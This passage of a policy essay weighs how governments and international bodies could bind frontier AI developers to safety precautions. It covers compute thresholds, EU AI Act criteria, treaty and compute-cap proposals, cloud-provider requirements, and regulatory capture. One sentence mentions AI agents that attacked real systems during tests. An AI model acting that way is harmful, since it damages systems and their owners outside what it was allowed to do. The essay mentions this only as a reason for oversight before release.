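Fixed computing thresholds also become less selective as developers use more computing power. If a developer used $10^{25}$ calculations for a model this year and quadrupled that every year, it would cross the $10^{26}$ threshold in about 20 months, whether or not other developers copied it. The regulator would have more firms to supervise but know no more about which were hubs.

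One provision of the EU AI Act comes closer to counting ties. The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, and one criterion is the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This criterion counts customers, not competitors that might copy the developer's precautions, but it would identify a supplier on which many adapters depend. A body that wanted to target hubs could ask legislators for similar criteria based on the number of adapted models or cloud customers.

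### Proposals for an international body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms. It would check whether each state's rules met common standards and whether the state enforced them. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and stop exporting specialised chips to those states. Similar arrangements already exist for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. The proposal does not cover AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

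*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could start by agreeing on minimum standards and using trade restrictions to persuade others to join. Suppose three outside states would gain from keeping lax rules by amounts worth 20%, 40% and 60% of their AI-related trade. Each state joins once members account for a share of its trade larger than that gain. If the founding members account for 30% of each state's trade, the first state joins. If each new member adds 20 percentage points, the second state joins when the share reaches 50%, and the third joins at 70%. If the founders account for only 15%, none of the three joins.

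The choice of founding members therefore matters a lot. If the United States stayed out, members would have to reject goods containing AI from most of the leading developers, which would hurt their own economies. They might then weaken the ban before it persuaded anyone.

Other proposals rely more on controlling computing power. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those in charge of advanced hardware would report to the agency how much computing they did, and member states would restrict exports of that hardware to non-members. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts an agreement under which states would disclose where they hold large amounts of advanced hardware and negotiate access for independent evaluators.

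A government could also require cloud companies to demand precautions from their customers. US rules already restrict who may use some advanced chips remotely. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) dates these rules to 16 November. Requiring precautions of only one cloud company's customers would achieve little, because OpenAI and Anthropic each have more than one supplier. If the requirement applied only to Microsoft, both could move work to Amazon, and Anthropic could also use Google. The requirement would have to cover all three companies and bar them from exempting their own AI models.

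### Objections and replies

Many governments do not want outsiders deciding how they regulate AI. At the November summit of Pacific Rim economies, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Other governments have the same reason to object to control through chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the strongest technical controls, such as switching chips off remotely, would concentrate power in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States.

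Certifying states would partly answer this objection, since each government would still write and enforce its own rules. Another proposal would require several governments to approve certain training before it could go ahead, so that no single state would control whether it happened. Nobody has yet put a detailed design for this into practice. Neither approach gives a state much choice if refusing to join means losing access to chips and export markets.

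Developers could not escape the EU rules by moving their head offices to places with weaker ones, because the EU rules apply to any company that offers a model there. It is less clear whether a developer could take more care in Europe than elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views. One is that developers can sell the same model everywhere and produce the extra documents only for Europe, so the rules have little effect abroad. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, holding a hub to the rules in Europe could also make its products safer elsewhere.

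Developers have good reason to keep their models secret, since an inspector could copy one and give it to a rival or a foreign government. Researchers are developing ways to check how much computing went into training without revealing the model. These methods could verify that a company had kept to a limit on computing, but not that it had tested its model properly. To check that, inspectors still need access to the model and the company's records.

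Companies may also capture the body that supervises them. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. The risk is greatest when a body depends on a few hubs for both expertise and cooperation. Limiting duties to large developers would spare small ones much of the cost, but it wouldn't stop the large ones from weakening the standard. Under the accord, companies hire the auditors that check them. A public body could instead collect a fee from each company and assign the auditor itself, so that companies couldn't replace a strict one.

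One argument for leaving oversight to the firms is their knowledge. National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, and suggests that the law might require effective controls and independent tests but let companies choose the methods. This would also be less likely to slow useful innovation. But companies would still decide how much risk to accept, even though they can take all of the gains and don't bear all of the harm. A legal duty to act on an auditor's findings would address that problem better than a voluntary audit.

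States have courts, budgets and a public mandate that a new international body would lack. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI, because they can't control how American companies build it. This is a reasonable use of limited power where particular products cause the harm, but it does less about dangers that arise before release, such as the agents that attacked real systems during tests. Trager and colleagues argue that national rules alone are not enough, because the harms and the supply chains cross borders.

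### Assigning the steps

A plan to bind Anthropic and OpenAI in an early race would rely on the earlier map, which shows that three other firms have investment ties to both. The FTC is best placed to check that map, at least for deals involving US companies. It has already studied three partnerships using internal documents and could demand newer contracts.

The Commission could impose most of the binding requirements. It can enforce the EU's duties on both companies for the models they offer there, evaluate those models and restrict access to them if the companies don't comply. But the companies might accept exclusion from the EU market if it provides too small a share of their earnings. An American law could cover the rest of their business, but the White House accord can't because it has no legal force.

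National governments could provide the money by buying AI services only from developers that take agreed precautions with all their models, including those the government doesn't use. Japan already applies a narrower condition through a procurement guideline that asks suppliers to report AI incidents. In the early-race star, getting partners to copy a hub that was required to comply cost far less than compensating the hub for its own loss. A modest contract might therefore spread compliance to the partners once the hub was required to comply, but it would not persuade the hub to comply voluntarily.

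Somebody must then monitor whether the other developers follow, but each regulator would see only part of the result. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in their sample that assigns any body to combine incident reports from different developers. Regulators could begin to fix this by sharing reports, if their laws allowed it.

No body can now hold American and Chinese hubs to the same precautions wherever they operate. The European Commission can impose common duties on Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but only for models they offer in the EU. The US government can order American companies to comply at home and can restrict Alibaba's access to chips, while the Chinese government can order Alibaba to comply. The two governments could impose matching rules and let inspectors check both sides, but no agreement they have announced requires this.
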